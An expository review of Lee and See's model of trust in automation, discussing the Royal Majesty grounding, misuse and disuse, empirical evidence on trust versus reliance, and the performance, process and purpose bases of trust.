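# Lee and See's model of trust in automation: purpose, process and performance

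## The problem of misuse and disuse, and where the model came from

Research on trust in automation belongs to human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It examines how people such as pilots, ships' officers and plant operators choose between leaving a job to an automatic system and doing it themselves. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John D. Lee and Katrina A. See, engineers at the University of Iowa, combined the scattered work on this choice into a single model. Automation was then spreading through aviation, shipping, process control and cars. People tend to use systems they trust and avoid those they don't, and either habit can be a mistake. The paper opens with examples of both, including a cruise ship that ran aground and paper mills whose operators rejected the new controllers.

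### The ship and the mills

The fullest account of the accident is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. An autopilot steered it, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates a position from heading and speed and ignores any wind or current pushing the ship sideways. The receiver flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed the autopilot to read the flag. At 22:25 the next evening, the ship ran onto a shoal off Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was.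 Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

Lee and See wrote that the drift lasted 24 hours. The NTSB wrote that the crew missed the error for more than 34 hours, roughly the length of the whole voyage. By the NTSB's clock times, about 33.5 hours passed between the cable coming loose and the grounding.

The officers had several chances to catch the error. The receiver displayed two small abbreviations, one for dead reckoning and one for a failed satellite position. But it sat in the chart room behind the main console, its built-in alarm lasted one second, and the installer had not connected it to a louder one. The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, as the captain required, but they took the figures from the same receiver, so the plots could not reveal the error. The autopilot had an alarm for bad position data, which compared the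 receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning. It could not detect the error once both devices were calculating from the same compass and speed readings. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. Regularly comparing the receiver's position with the Loran-C position would have exposed the error.

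On the last evening the chief officer picked up a buoy on radar and took it for the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles to the west. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy on the route but told the captain he had. He testified that he did so because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water dead ahead, the second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

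The NTSB named the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge as part of the probable cause, alongside poor training by the cruise line, faults in the system's design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to respond to the cues. The grounding is therefore good evidence that people can keep relying on automation long after it has become unreliable, but it is weaker evidence about trust itself, because nobody had measured the officers' trust. The investigators inferred it from testimony that the officers thought GPS better than the other instruments, and from the three and a half years in which it had worked well for them.

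The example of the mills comes from fieldwork by Shoshana Zuboff, who studied workplaces as computers arrived and published her account in 1988. Some operators rejected the automated controllers, and Lee and See judged that this undermined the controllers' potential benefits. *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, a review of Zuboff's book, describes pulp-mill workers who used to walk the floor but now sat in front of screens, unsure what the symbols meant or what pressing a button did. Some watched the old floors on closed-circuit television to reassure themselves. One operator told Zuboff that he used to judge a boiler by its sound and a furnace by the colour of its fire, and that he felt uneasy away from them.

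There is no accident report for the mills. Lee and See mention the rejected controllers in only one sentence of their introduction and give no figure for lost output. Harm from disuse is also harder to document, since no accident happens when a good controller sits idle.

### The vocabulary

Lee and See define automation as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This includes the ship's receiver and autopilot but not a paper chart. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the automation do the task or acting on its output. They describe reliance as all-or-nothing but acknowledge that this is a simplification, because many systems have a complex set of modes and people often rely on them by degrees.

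Capability, which Lee and See also call trustworthiness, is how well the automation actually achieves the user's goals in a given situation. The definition includes the situation because capability can change while the equipment on the bridge looks the same. At noon on 9 June, the Royal Majesty's receiver could fix the ship's position to within 100 metres. An hour later it could no longer fix the position, but the officers relied on it as before.

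The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and it can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, often because false alarms have taught people to ignore it. Lee and See adopt a version in which misuse happens when people inadvertently violate an assumption on which the automation depends. The officers of the Royal Majesty did this when they relied on an autopilot that needed satellite positions, unaware that it had lost them.

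Parasuraman and Riley also used a third term, abuse, which Lee and See did not adopt. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, and it can lead to misuse and disuse. The term arguably applies to the Royal Majesty, where the main console went on displaying positions in the same way after the receiver had lost its satellites, and an officer who wanted to check had to leave his seat. Much of Lee and See's practical advice concerns the design of displays, but using only the terms misuse and disuse places the fault in the user's behaviour, and the equipment's design contributed to some of the officers' misplaced confidence.

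### Where the ideas came from

Lee and See credit Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with suggesting that trust might mediate between people and machines as it does between people. They trace the idea to a 1975 paper and a workshop report, Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984). Supervisory control means starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. The operator does little of the task by hand and spends most of the time deciding whether to step in, a decision that trust might be expected to affect.

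In an early paper on military command systems, Sheridan also listed seven attributes that he thought such trust depends on. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, revisited them: statistical reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability, making intentions plain, familiarity, and dependence. He regards the last two as attributes of the user and the other five as properties of the machine. Robustness and understandability have close counterparts in Lee and See's model.

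Bonnie Muir proposed a model of trust in machines based on theories of trust between people. She and Moray tested it in two experiments, reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), in which people supervised a simulated industrial process. The operators' trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. They used automation they trusted and took manual control from automation they distrusted. They also monitored trusted automation less, which is worrying given the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty.

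Neville Moray, Muir's co-author, chaired the committee for Lee's 1992 doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. That year, Lee and Moray also published a study of operators running a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. They named three general bases of trust: performance, process and purpose, or roughly what the automation does, how it works and why someone built it. The 2004 model keeps all three names.

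The threefold division owes much to research on trust between people. In 1985, John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna argued that trust in close relationships begins with finding a partner predictable, progresses to seeing the partner as dependable, and ends in a kind of faith. Zuboff's workers moved similarly from trial and error with their new machines to understanding how the technology worked, and then to a leap of faith. Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, writing about organisations in 1995, reduced a large literature to three things people look for in someone they might trust: ability, integrity and benevolence. Lee and See noted that other researchers had cited that paper 203 times by April 2003, far more than anything else on trust.

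Lee and See apply the idea of benevolence to automation, such as a pump controller, though they concede that automation has no intentions and, unlike a colleague, does not notice whether its user trusts it. They reason that automation reflects its designers' intentions, and that people may attribute motives to sophisticated machines anyway.

They could also draw on a 2000 experiment by Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues, in which participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump either way. Participants were more willing to delegate to the supposed operator if they thought they themselves came across as untrustworthy, but this concern did not affect delegation to the machine. Trust was more strongly linked to the decision to delegate for the machine than for the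 person, possibly because people working with a machine feel that they alone have final responsibility. The results give Lee and See some support, since trust does seem to matter with machines, but the considerations around it differ, so findings about couples or managers can't simply be applied to machines.

### What kind of paper it is, and where the model applies

Lee and See's 2004 paper is a narrative review that also proposes a conceptual model. It reports no new data, does not pool earlier results statistically, and sets no rules for which studies to include. Lee and See wanted to bring together a fast-growing set of findings that seemed to conflict, connect them with research on trust in other fields, and draw out what they call tentative advice on design and training. Fifteen years later, Sheridan described the paper as an extensive review and a qualitative model. *A Framework of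 Automation Use*, by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), had already started from the errors of misuse and disuse. Lee and See present their model as a complement to that group's work, which covers motivation and effort in more detail.

Some parts of the model have more evidence behind them than others, so a reader has to check the studies supporting each part. Lee and See cited several laboratory studies on how faults affect trust. They relied largely on research about trust between people when describing the influence of personality, organisation and culture, and said that very little work had looked at these factors in automation.

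Lee and See's central claim is that trust guides reliance when complexity makes it impractical to understand the automation completely and when the situation calls for responses that no procedure specifies. Trust matters less in a stable workplace with clear rules. As systems become more complicated, nobody can supervise every step or work through every option, and trust replaces some of that effort. Lee and See define trust as an attitude of expecting that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something.

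The Royal Majesty's watch officers could not reasonably have known that one manufacturer's autopilot ignored another manufacturer's data flag, so to that extent they had to trust the system. But they didn't need to understand the flag to compare two position readings in the chart room, which was practical and which the NTSB regarded as ordinary good seamanship. The model has to explain how trust can help people act when they can't check a system, and how it can also lead them to skip checks they could easily make.

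Lee and See limit where they expect trust to matter. It should influence reliance on complex, imperfect automation when changing conditions require people to adapt to unforeseen events and they cannot weigh every option. It has no influence when a person doesn't depend on the automation for anything they want. Even within these limits, trust alone does not determine whether people rely on automation. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Sheridan's example of a case clearly outside the limits is the mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor in an emergency. It acts at once and without an operator, so almost nothing about it matters except its reliability. Most cases are less clear, and Lee and See give no measure of how complex a system must be before trust matters. They hoped that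 later work with the model would make the limits more precise.

Lee and See draw the model as a loop. A display gives a person information about the automation's purpose, process and performance, at various levels of detail. The person processes it analytically, analogically and affectively and forms beliefs, from which trust develops. Together with other attitudes, such as self-confidence, trust shapes an intention to rely on the automation, which leads to reliance if circumstances permit. Reliance then affects what the person can observe of the automation, and this feeds back into trust. Individual, organisational, cultural and environmental context influences different stages of the loop. Calibration, resolution and specificity describe how well trust fits the automation's capability.

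## Trust as an attitude, distinct from belief, intention and reliance

In Lee and See's loop, trust comes after a person's beliefs about the automation and before the intention to rely on it. They chose this position carefully because earlier researchers had used "trust" for everything from a belief to an action. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in an uncertain situation where the person is vulnerable.

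An agent is a person or a piece of automation that acts on the world on someone's behalf, so a controller that opens and closes a valve is an agent but a spanner isn't. The definition includes goals because an operator with no stake in a pump has no reason to trust or distrust whatever runs it. Uncertainty matters because an operator who knew exactly what the controller would do next could act on that knowledge without needing trust. Vulnerability means that the operator stands to lose something if the controller fails.

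Uncertainty and vulnerability are features of the situation, which makes trust difficult to study in the laboratory. A student who rates a simulated controller for course credit loses very little when it fails, so the definition, read strictly, hardly applies to her. Many laboratory studies of trust share this weakness.

### Expectation, willingness and behaviour

Two imaginary operators at a pasteurisation plant show why the definition of trust matters. Owen trusts the automatic pump controller. When the inflow surges, he intends to switch it on, but entering the settings takes a minute and he has ten seconds, so he works the pump by hand. Ruth distrusts the same controller because it once overfilled a tank on her shift. Tonight the manual control is broken, so she leaves the pump to the controller and watches it.

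In 1967, the psychologist Julian Rotter defined trust as an expectation that one can rely on another's word, promise or written statement. If a definition like this is adapted to machines, Owen trusts the controller and Ruth doesn't, as is also true under Lee and See's definition. The two definitions differ because an expectation can be just an estimate of what will happen, while an attitude includes how the person feels about it. Lee and See are a little loose on this point, since they group "attitude or expectation" definitions together and then adopt a framework that separates beliefs from attitudes.

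Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, based on the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Owen clearly meets this definition. Ruth accepts the risk, but out of necessity rather than from the favourable expectation the definition requires, so she probably doesn't trust the controller on this definition either. A researcher who asked only whether she was willing to leave the pump to it would still record a yes.

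Other researchers, including Morton Deutsch in 1960, treated trust as a behavioural result, the state of risk that people enter by acting. This definition reverses the conclusions about Ruth and Owen: Ruth trusts the controller because she has made herself dependent on it, and Owen does not because he worked the pump himself.

Lee and See object that defining trust as an intention or a behaviour confuses the effects of trust with those of other factors, such as workload and self-confidence. At the plant, a manager who made this mistake might see Owen working by hand and send him on a course to build trust he already has, when he needs a quicker settings screen. The same manager might take Ruth's reliance as approval and never ask about the tank.

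### From belief to reliance

Lee and See distinguish trust from belief, intention and reliance using a framework that the social psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen developed in the 1970s. Beliefs are the information a person has, from experience or from what others report. An attitude is an affective evaluation of those beliefs, so it involves feeling as well as judgement. Attitudes shape intentions, which become behaviour as far as circumstances and the person's mental limits allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour.

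Any of the links between belief, trust, intention and reliance can fail. Owen and Ruth may read the same maintenance log and form the same belief about how often the controller goes wrong, yet Ruth, who had to deal with the overfilled tank, may trust it less.

Considerations other than trust also affect whether a person intends to rely on the controller, such as the effort of setting it up. Ruth's broken manual control is another, because it gives her a reason to rely on the controller that has nothing to do with trust. Owen's obstacle comes later, between intention and reliance, because he forms the intention but lacks the time to carry it out.

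Ruth's distrust can matter even though it doesn't change her reliance. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) describes an operator under heavy workload who must depend on a system she does not trust. The conflict may add to her stress and make her watch the automation more, leaving less attention for her other tasks. A colleague who trusted the same equipment could attend to those tasks, though a record of which pumps were on automatic would be the same for both operators.

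### How closely reliance follows trust

Lee and See claim that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. This could describe a strong link with a few exceptions, or a link so weak that knowing how much someone trusts the automation would barely help a designer predict whether they will rely on it.

Patton and Wickens (2024) use "dependence" to mean using automation or acting on its advice. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, they reviewed the published correlations between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

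Patton's dissertation reviews studies of the same question that measured trust by questionnaire and dependence by what people did. She found 14 articles on the general relationship. The average correlation was 0.15 (0.13 in her discussion), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring 0.15 gives the share of the variation in dependence that trust accounts for, about 2 per cent. Individual correlations ran from −0.23 to 0.71, and 8 of the 25 in her table were negative. Weighting the listed correlations by sample size barely changes the average, to about 0.16.

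Some of the low correlations between trust and use of automation come from the experiments that Lee and See built on. Patton lists three correlations for Lee and Moray's 1992 pasteurisation study, ranging from −0.17 to −0.23. Muir and Moray's two experiments gave correlations of −0.16 and 0.71, each based on six people. Lee and See cited both papers as evidence that trust is a meaningful concept for describing how people work with automation, and added that people tend to rely on automation they trust.

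The two findings can both be right, because a correlation across people measures only whether the more trusting members of a group also rely more. Suppose Owen generally uses the controller more than Ruth does, but each uses it more on days when they trust it more. Trust would then guide reliance in both of them, but a comparison between the two could miss it. Noise in the questionnaires also pulls correlations towards zero. An average correlation of 0.15 therefore can't show whether the link within each person is strong or weak.

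Experiments that change the automation itself come closer to testing the model's claim. Patton and Wickens found that making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. This is roughly what one would expect if habit, effort and lack of alternatives limited how much the attitude changed behaviour. Patton also mentions several studies in which trust statistically explained part of the effect of reliability on dependence, though she doesn't think they allow strong conclusions about how trust and dependence are related.

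Causation may also run the other way, from reliance to trust. According to Patton, Sheridan suggested in 1989 that people trust automation more when they depend on it, because they want to trust whatever they depend on. If so, Ruth might stop distrusting the controller after a month of broken manual controls, even if the controller had not changed.

Patton found a closer link between trust and monitoring. People who trusted automation more looked at it less, with a correlation of −0.31 once she excluded a study in which people had to click for extra information. She suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust, but the evidence is thin. In her table, the figure comes from three correlations in two studies, one with 35 participants and the other with six.

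### When ratings and behaviour come apart

Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, analysed videos of 25 drivers in a simulator at Old Dominion University in Virginia. The simulated car drove itself the same way for everyone, and only the instructions differed. The experimenters told one group that they had a Level 2 system, which steers and brakes while the driver stays ready to take over at any time. They told the other group to treat it as Level 3, where the system handles all the driving and the driver need only be ready to take over when asked. Each driver went through eight near-misses with another vehicle, which an experimenter steered towards the collision point.

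Petkac and colleagues scored the drivers' hand positions from 1 (resting away from the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top). They took a high position to mean low trust, following an earlier study in which drivers who reported less trust held the wheel higher. Around the time of the collision alert, the Level 2 group averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 group 2.45 (p = 0.007). The groups' questionnaire scores did not differ significantly (3.56 against 3.70 on one trust scale, and 6.88 against 8.53 on another). Petkac and colleagues concluded that behavioural measures may capture aspects of trust that questionnaires do not. They suggested that drivers' memory of how much they had trusted the car might have faded by the time they filled in the questionnaires.

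The instructions are a simpler explanation for whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel. The experimenters told the Level 2 group to do so and gave the Level 3 group no such instruction. Drivers who followed their instructions would produce the same result even if both groups trusted the automation equally. Petkac and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have affected compliance, but the wording they single out is the Level 3 group's order to be ready to take over.

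The ratings also don't clearly show that the groups trusted the car equally. On the second scale the Level 2 drivers gave lower ratings, which fits the lower trust their hand position suggested. The difference was about half a standard deviation, which a study of 25 people can easily miss. Most correlations between hand position and the trust scales were not significant. The only significant one was the opposite of what the theory predicts, since Level 3 drivers who reported less distrust held the wheel higher. The study is good evidence that behaviour can change for reasons other than trust, but it is a poor basis for treating hand position as the truer measure of trust, because that treats Ruth's reliance as evidence of what she feels.

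An earlier driving experiment, *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), had a similar outcome. Drivers with high and low awareness of the road situation reported similar trust but behaved clearly differently. Reported trust was only weakly related to how quickly drivers took over and how far they were from a collision.

Trust and reliance are more likely to agree when both are measured by questionnaire. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), people supervising an autonomous system rated both their trust and their reliance. Each extra point of trust went with about 0.63 of a point more reliance. But someone who says she trusts a system may also say she relies on it, whatever she does at the controls, so we learn little from this result about the last link in the chain. The study also leaves out the people most like Ruth, since nobody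 rated their trust at 0, 1 or 2.

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested the link between trust and reliance with 17 US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. The aviators managed four simulated tasks at once in trials of about five minutes, and could switch on automation for any task at any time. They rated their general tendency to trust technology beforehand, and their trust in the automation after each of four trials.

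Neither rating predicted how long the aviators left the automation on. The kind of task mattered much more. Out of 68 opportunities for each task, they handed over resource management unprompted 59 times and target tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24. When prompted to use automation, they were more likely to accept if their workload was high. Changing the automation's reliability from 70 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference to its use.

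With 17 people, the study could have missed a modest effect of trust. The aviators also gave only one trust rating per trial for automation that did four different jobs, so they could not report trusting it to track a target but not to handle the radio. Still, these were trained operators with a free choice, and their trust ratings did not help predict what they would do.

### The charge that trust is a folk label

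If trust ratings predict behaviour so poorly, researchers may not need the concept of trust. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a broader version of this doubt in 2004, the year Lee and See's paper appeared. Their paper, *Human factors and folk models*, argued that the field too readily treats everyday ideas about the mind as scientific explanations. Their main example was complacency, the supposed tendency of automation to make its operators careless.

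They had three complaints about such ideas. A folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into specific things that researchers can measure. No result can prove it false. And people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

The grounding of the Royal Majesty shows how the first two complaints might apply to trust. An investigator could say that the officers did not compare the GPS with the Loran-C because they trusted the GPS too much, and then cite the missing comparison as evidence of that trust. The explanation would then only restate the behaviour, and nothing that happened on a voyage could contradict it. The officers' testimony about GPS was some independent evidence, but the NTSB collected it only after the grounding.

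Dekker and Hollnagel proposed paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to what people do. They argued that a model should specify what matters in human performance, and that its parameters should determine what researchers measure. For Ruth, that would mean recording how often she checks the tank level, how far it drifts before she acts, and whether either changes after a fault. If those records predicted what she did next, a trust rating would add nothing. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) later criticized the wider habit of treating people as components of a work system.

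In *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation*, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens (2008) answered criticism of the concepts of trust, mental workload and situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They pointed to a large body of experiments on all three. They argued that researchers can measure the concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and self-report, and can support the measurements with computational models. They also held that the concepts are distinct from human performance, falsifiable, and useful for predicting how well people and machines will perform together. As evidence, they looked for agreement among different kinds of measurement and for successful prediction.

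Wickens later co-wrote the 2024 review of trust and dependence, which found a correlation of about 0.15 between the two. This result supports one part of the 2008 reply and weakens another. So low a correlation is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust is just another name for reliance, since the two would then correlate almost perfectly, but it also suggests that trust predicts dependence poorly. The behavioural measures that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens accept create a further problem. Patton objects that many studies use dependence as their measure of trust. Such studies can't then use trust to explain dependence, and they are open to Dekker and Hollnagel's first complaint.

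Lee and See's chain avoids that circularity by separating the attitude from the behaviour, but this also makes contrary evidence easy to explain away. When someone trusts a controller but doesn't use it, a defender of the model can always say that the person was short of time or found the controller too much trouble to set up. Those explanations are credible only if researchers measure time and effort separately and state beforehand when they expect trust to affect use.

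Patton cites a 2015 review by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, who expected trust and reliance to be less closely related when people have little freedom to choose, or can't tell how much the automation is helping. The link should therefore be stronger where people can freely switch automation on and off. Six of the correlations in Patton's table come from this kind of use, and they average about 0.07, lower than the rest. The samples had between 6 and 23 people, so these results hardly refute the prediction, but they don't support it either. A better test would be to follow the same operators for weeks, giving them enough time and a working manual control, asking about their trust before each decision and recording what they then did.

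## Performance, process and purpose as the three bases of trust

In Lee and See's chain, the beliefs behind trust concern what the automation does (performance), how it does it (process) and why (purpose). Adaptive cruise control can illustrate all three. It holds a car at a speed the driver has chosen, and slows the car to keep a gap when the vehicle ahead is slower. Suppose that Helen, who drives to work by motorway, has just bought a car with this system.

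### What, how and why

Lee and See define performance as the automation's current and past operation, including its reliability, predictability and ability. For Helen, this means how often the car has slowed in time, and whether it did so in this morning's rain. She can judge that record only against her goals. If the system always brakes early and leaves a gap that other drivers keep cutting into, it performs well at avoiding collisions but poorly at getting her to work on time.

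Process is the degree to which the automation's algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the user's goals. A typical system uses radar to measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast the gap is closing. At motorway speeds, many systems ignore stationary objects because otherwise they would brake for road signs and bridges. If Helen knows this, she has good reason not to trust the system as she approaches a stationary queue, even if it has never failed. She is now judging the kind of machine it is rather than particular things it has done. Lee and See expect people to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable of doing the job. Both conditions matter because understanding an algorithm can give people a reason to trust it less.

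Purpose is the degree to which people are using the automation within its designers' intent. Helen's commute falls within that intent because manufacturers design the system mainly for motorways and similar roads, whereas driving on a winding lane full of cyclists would fall outside it. Lee and See also connect purpose with benevolence, the belief that the other party is well disposed towards you. This is a different idea, because on the lane Helen could be right that the engineers wished her well and still be wrong to switch the system on. The ambiguity matters little for cruise control, but it matters more for machines whose intended use is vague.

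Performance has the most evidence of the three bases, including Muir and Moray's finding that operators' trust depended mainly on perceived competence. In Lee and Moray's 1992 study, participants rated their trust in a pasteurisation plant on three scales, one for each basis. Changes in how well the plant ran explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two, and process ratings responded most to whether there was a fault. The ratings varied with different things, but factor analysis is needed to show whether people distinguish the three bases.

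The evidence on purpose is thinner. Lee and See cite, for example, a study in which people thought a television set showing only news had better content than one showing a mix of programs. The participants seem to have taken a narrow purpose as a sign of quality.

Later questionnaires don't settle much, because researchers have used "purpose" to mean quite different things. In Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), 56 drivers tried a partly automated car in a simulator and rated purpose lower than process or performance. But the purpose statements were about relying on the automation, feeling confident in it and its not failing, and none mentioned why it was built. Moritz Körber's questionnaire comes closer. According to *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* (Fröhlich, Mirnig and colleagues, 2022), it measures purpose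 by asking about the developers' intentions. That covers benevolence but not whether Helen is on the kind of road the automation was designed for.

### How much of the machine a person trusts

Lee and See use the term "attributional abstraction" for the range of information that supports trust, from what the automation does, to how it works, to why it was built. Helen can watch the car brake, but she has to attribute a method to it, and attributing a purpose takes her even further from what she can see. Lee and See combine this dimension with a second, level of detail, which describes how much of the machine she is trusting. She might trust the car's whole set of driver aids, one function, or a single mode of that function.

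| What Helen is trusting | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the driver aids together | How often she has had to step in | How steering, braking and warnings share the sensors | Helping a driver who stays in charge |
| Adaptive cruise control | How reliably it slows for traffic | Radar measures the gap and the closing speed | Motorways and similar roads |
| Its stop-and-go mode | How smoothly it stops and pulls away | Rules for when the car may restart by itself | Slow queues |

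Information in one row may be of little use in another. Couch and Jones found in 1997 that a person's trust in others generally had no reliable relationship with their trust in a particular individual. Employees also seem to judge a supervisor by ability, integrity and benevolence, but an organisation by support and fair treatment. Likewise, in the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. So Helen may admire the manufacturer and still refuse to use stop-and-go.

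### Fourteen earlier lists

To show that three bases are enough, Lee and See made a table of the qualities that make someone trustworthy according to 14 earlier publications, and assigned each item to performance, process or purpose. Mishra, for example, had combined a literature review with interviews of 33 managers and arrived at competency, reliability, openness and concern. Lee and See put the first two under performance, openness under process and concern under purpose. Of the table's 51 items, 19 are under performance, 19 under process and 13 under purpose.

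Many of the assignments are easy to accept, such as grouping ability with competence and expertise, or motives with intentions and loyalty. Others look forced. The sociologist Bernard Barber used "persistence" for the expectation that the natural and moral order will continue. Jieun Lee explains that this was the most general of his three expectations. Lee and See count it as process, though it isn't about how any agent works. They put sincerity under process but the motivation to lie under purpose. They also put congeniality under performance, though it is hardly a skill. They describe predictability as a characteristic of performance in their text but list it under process in their table. Körber also put it under process.

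Only half of the 14 publications have items under all three headings. Five have nothing under process and instead describe trust in terms of whether someone is able to help and means to. This is less surprising given that all but one of the 14 lists come from research on people, and we rarely inspect the methods of a friend or a manager as an engineer inspects a controller. The exception is Zuboff's fieldwork, in which the three steps workers went through fit the headings neatly.

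Lee and See give no rule for classifying the difficult cases, so other researchers could have filled in the table differently. The table shows that the three headings are broad enough to cover most of what earlier writers had proposed, but not that those writers had all found the same three things.

### Reasoning from one basis to another

A driver seldom has full information on all three bases, and Lee and See expect people to fill the gaps by inference. Helen may notice that the car slows for moving lorries but not for a parked one, guess that the radar filters out stationary objects, and conclude that the designers had flowing traffic in mind. She can also reason in the other direction. If the manual recommends motorways, she may suppose that the sensor points mostly straight ahead, and predict that it will stop detecting the car in front on a tight bend.

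Such inferences can just as easily be wrong as right. After several hundred successful stops behind moving traffic, Helen might conclude that the system detects any car, moving or not. The officers of the Royal Majesty may likewise have inferred too much from years of accurate position readings.

Lee and See speak of poor correspondence when an inference contradicts what the person observes. For example, Helen reasons that radar doesn't need light and should therefore work in fog, but the system switches itself off one foggy morning. Poor coherence is a contradiction between the bases. A brochure might present the system as a way to relax on long drives, while the manual describes a sensing method that requires her to watch for stopped traffic. She could notice that contradiction before she ever drives the car. Lee and See expect both problems to harm trust.

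The distinction between poor coherence and poor correspondence is less clear in Lee and See's example of poor coherence, a manager whose actions don't match his stated intentions. Staff observe his actions, and presumably they had inferred from his intentions how he would act, so this is poor correspondence as well. Any clash that involves performance will tend to be both, because people usually learn about performance by watching. The two are clearly separate only when the clash is between process and purpose.

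There is some evidence that unexplained behaviour lowers trust even when results are good. In another experiment in her thesis, Jieun Lee rebuilt Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant and analysed data from nine operators. When the display misreported the pump's rate by random amounts, they rated their trust at about 75 out of 100, against 83 with an accurate display (p = 0.04). Their production scores did not differ detectably. Trust did not clearly drop when the display always read 10 per cent too high. An operator can learn to allow for a constant error but cannot predict random ones.

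### Why one basis is fragile

If Helen trusts the system only because of its braking record, a single late stop damages her one reason to trust it. If she also knows how the radar works, she may be able to trace the late stop to a cause, such as a motorcycle at the edge of the lane, and keep trusting the system in other conditions. Lee and See draw this idea from research on trust between people, where trust with only one basis tends to be volatile, and trust based on understanding someone's motives survives better than trust based on their reliability alone. They suggest this explains why trust in automation sometimes looks robust and at other times collapses.

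Jieun Lee's driving study comes close to testing this with machines. Half the drivers learned beforehand what a request to take over would look and sound like, and that heavy fog, heavy rain or a broken sensor might cause one. The others learned only that they would sometimes have to take over. On the third drive, the automation handed back control on a bend with five seconds' notice. Trust fell by about 1 to 3 points out of 100 among the better-informed drivers and by 4 to 6 points among the rest. This difference is in the expected direction, but the course of trust over the whole experiment did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.75). The effect may be real but too small to detect with 56 people. A couple of sentences about fog and sensors may also be too little to give drivers an understanding of process.

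Robust trust can also be misplaced. A driver who is sure that the manufacturer means well may keep trusting the car after several late stops that should have lowered her trust.

### Stages or levels?

Muir predicted that trust in machines would develop in the order that Rempel, Holmes and Zanna had described for couples, from predictability through dependability to faith. These stages correspond roughly to performance, process and purpose. Muir and Moray asked the operators of their simulated plant to rate, at several points, its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their overall trust. They found the reverse order, with faith the best predictor of overall trust at first, followed by dependability and then predictability.

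Lee and See resolved the conflict by treating the three as levels of attribution, any of which can be the starting point for trust. Someone who meets a new romantic partner has no statement of the partner's purpose and has to begin with behaviour, so faith comes last. The plant's operators had a written description of what the automation was for but no experience of it, so faith could come first. On this reading, the order depends on what people learn from the display, the manual and the training, and when they learn it.

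That fits both Muir's prediction and the result that contradicted it, which is a reason for some suspicion. If a theory allows any order, no observed order can contradict it. The levels reading does predict, however, that people should rely most on whichever basis they have information about at the time. A researcher could test this by giving one group of drivers the braking record and another group only the intended use. The researcher would need to state beforehand which basis each group's trust will follow, because it is too easy afterwards to find some information that would explain whatever happened.

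Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, think the bases of trust in machines still usually develop in a certain order. A machine's purpose is normally obvious before anyone uses it, so people trust it on that basis straight away. Performance becomes a competing basis once they have seen the machine work. This is close to what Muir and Moray found, but attempts to repeat their experiment have had different results.

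In Jieun Lee's rebuilt plant, dependability was the best predictor of overall trust at all four points she examined, from the operators' first use of the automatic pump to the main experiment. It accounted for 86 to 92 per cent of the variation in trust, while faith accounted for 26 to 69 per cent. Long, Lee and colleagues ran two further experiments with the plant, reported in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (2022). One of them used engineering students, as the original study had. Dependability again predicted trust best at the start, and predictability and faith became predictors later.

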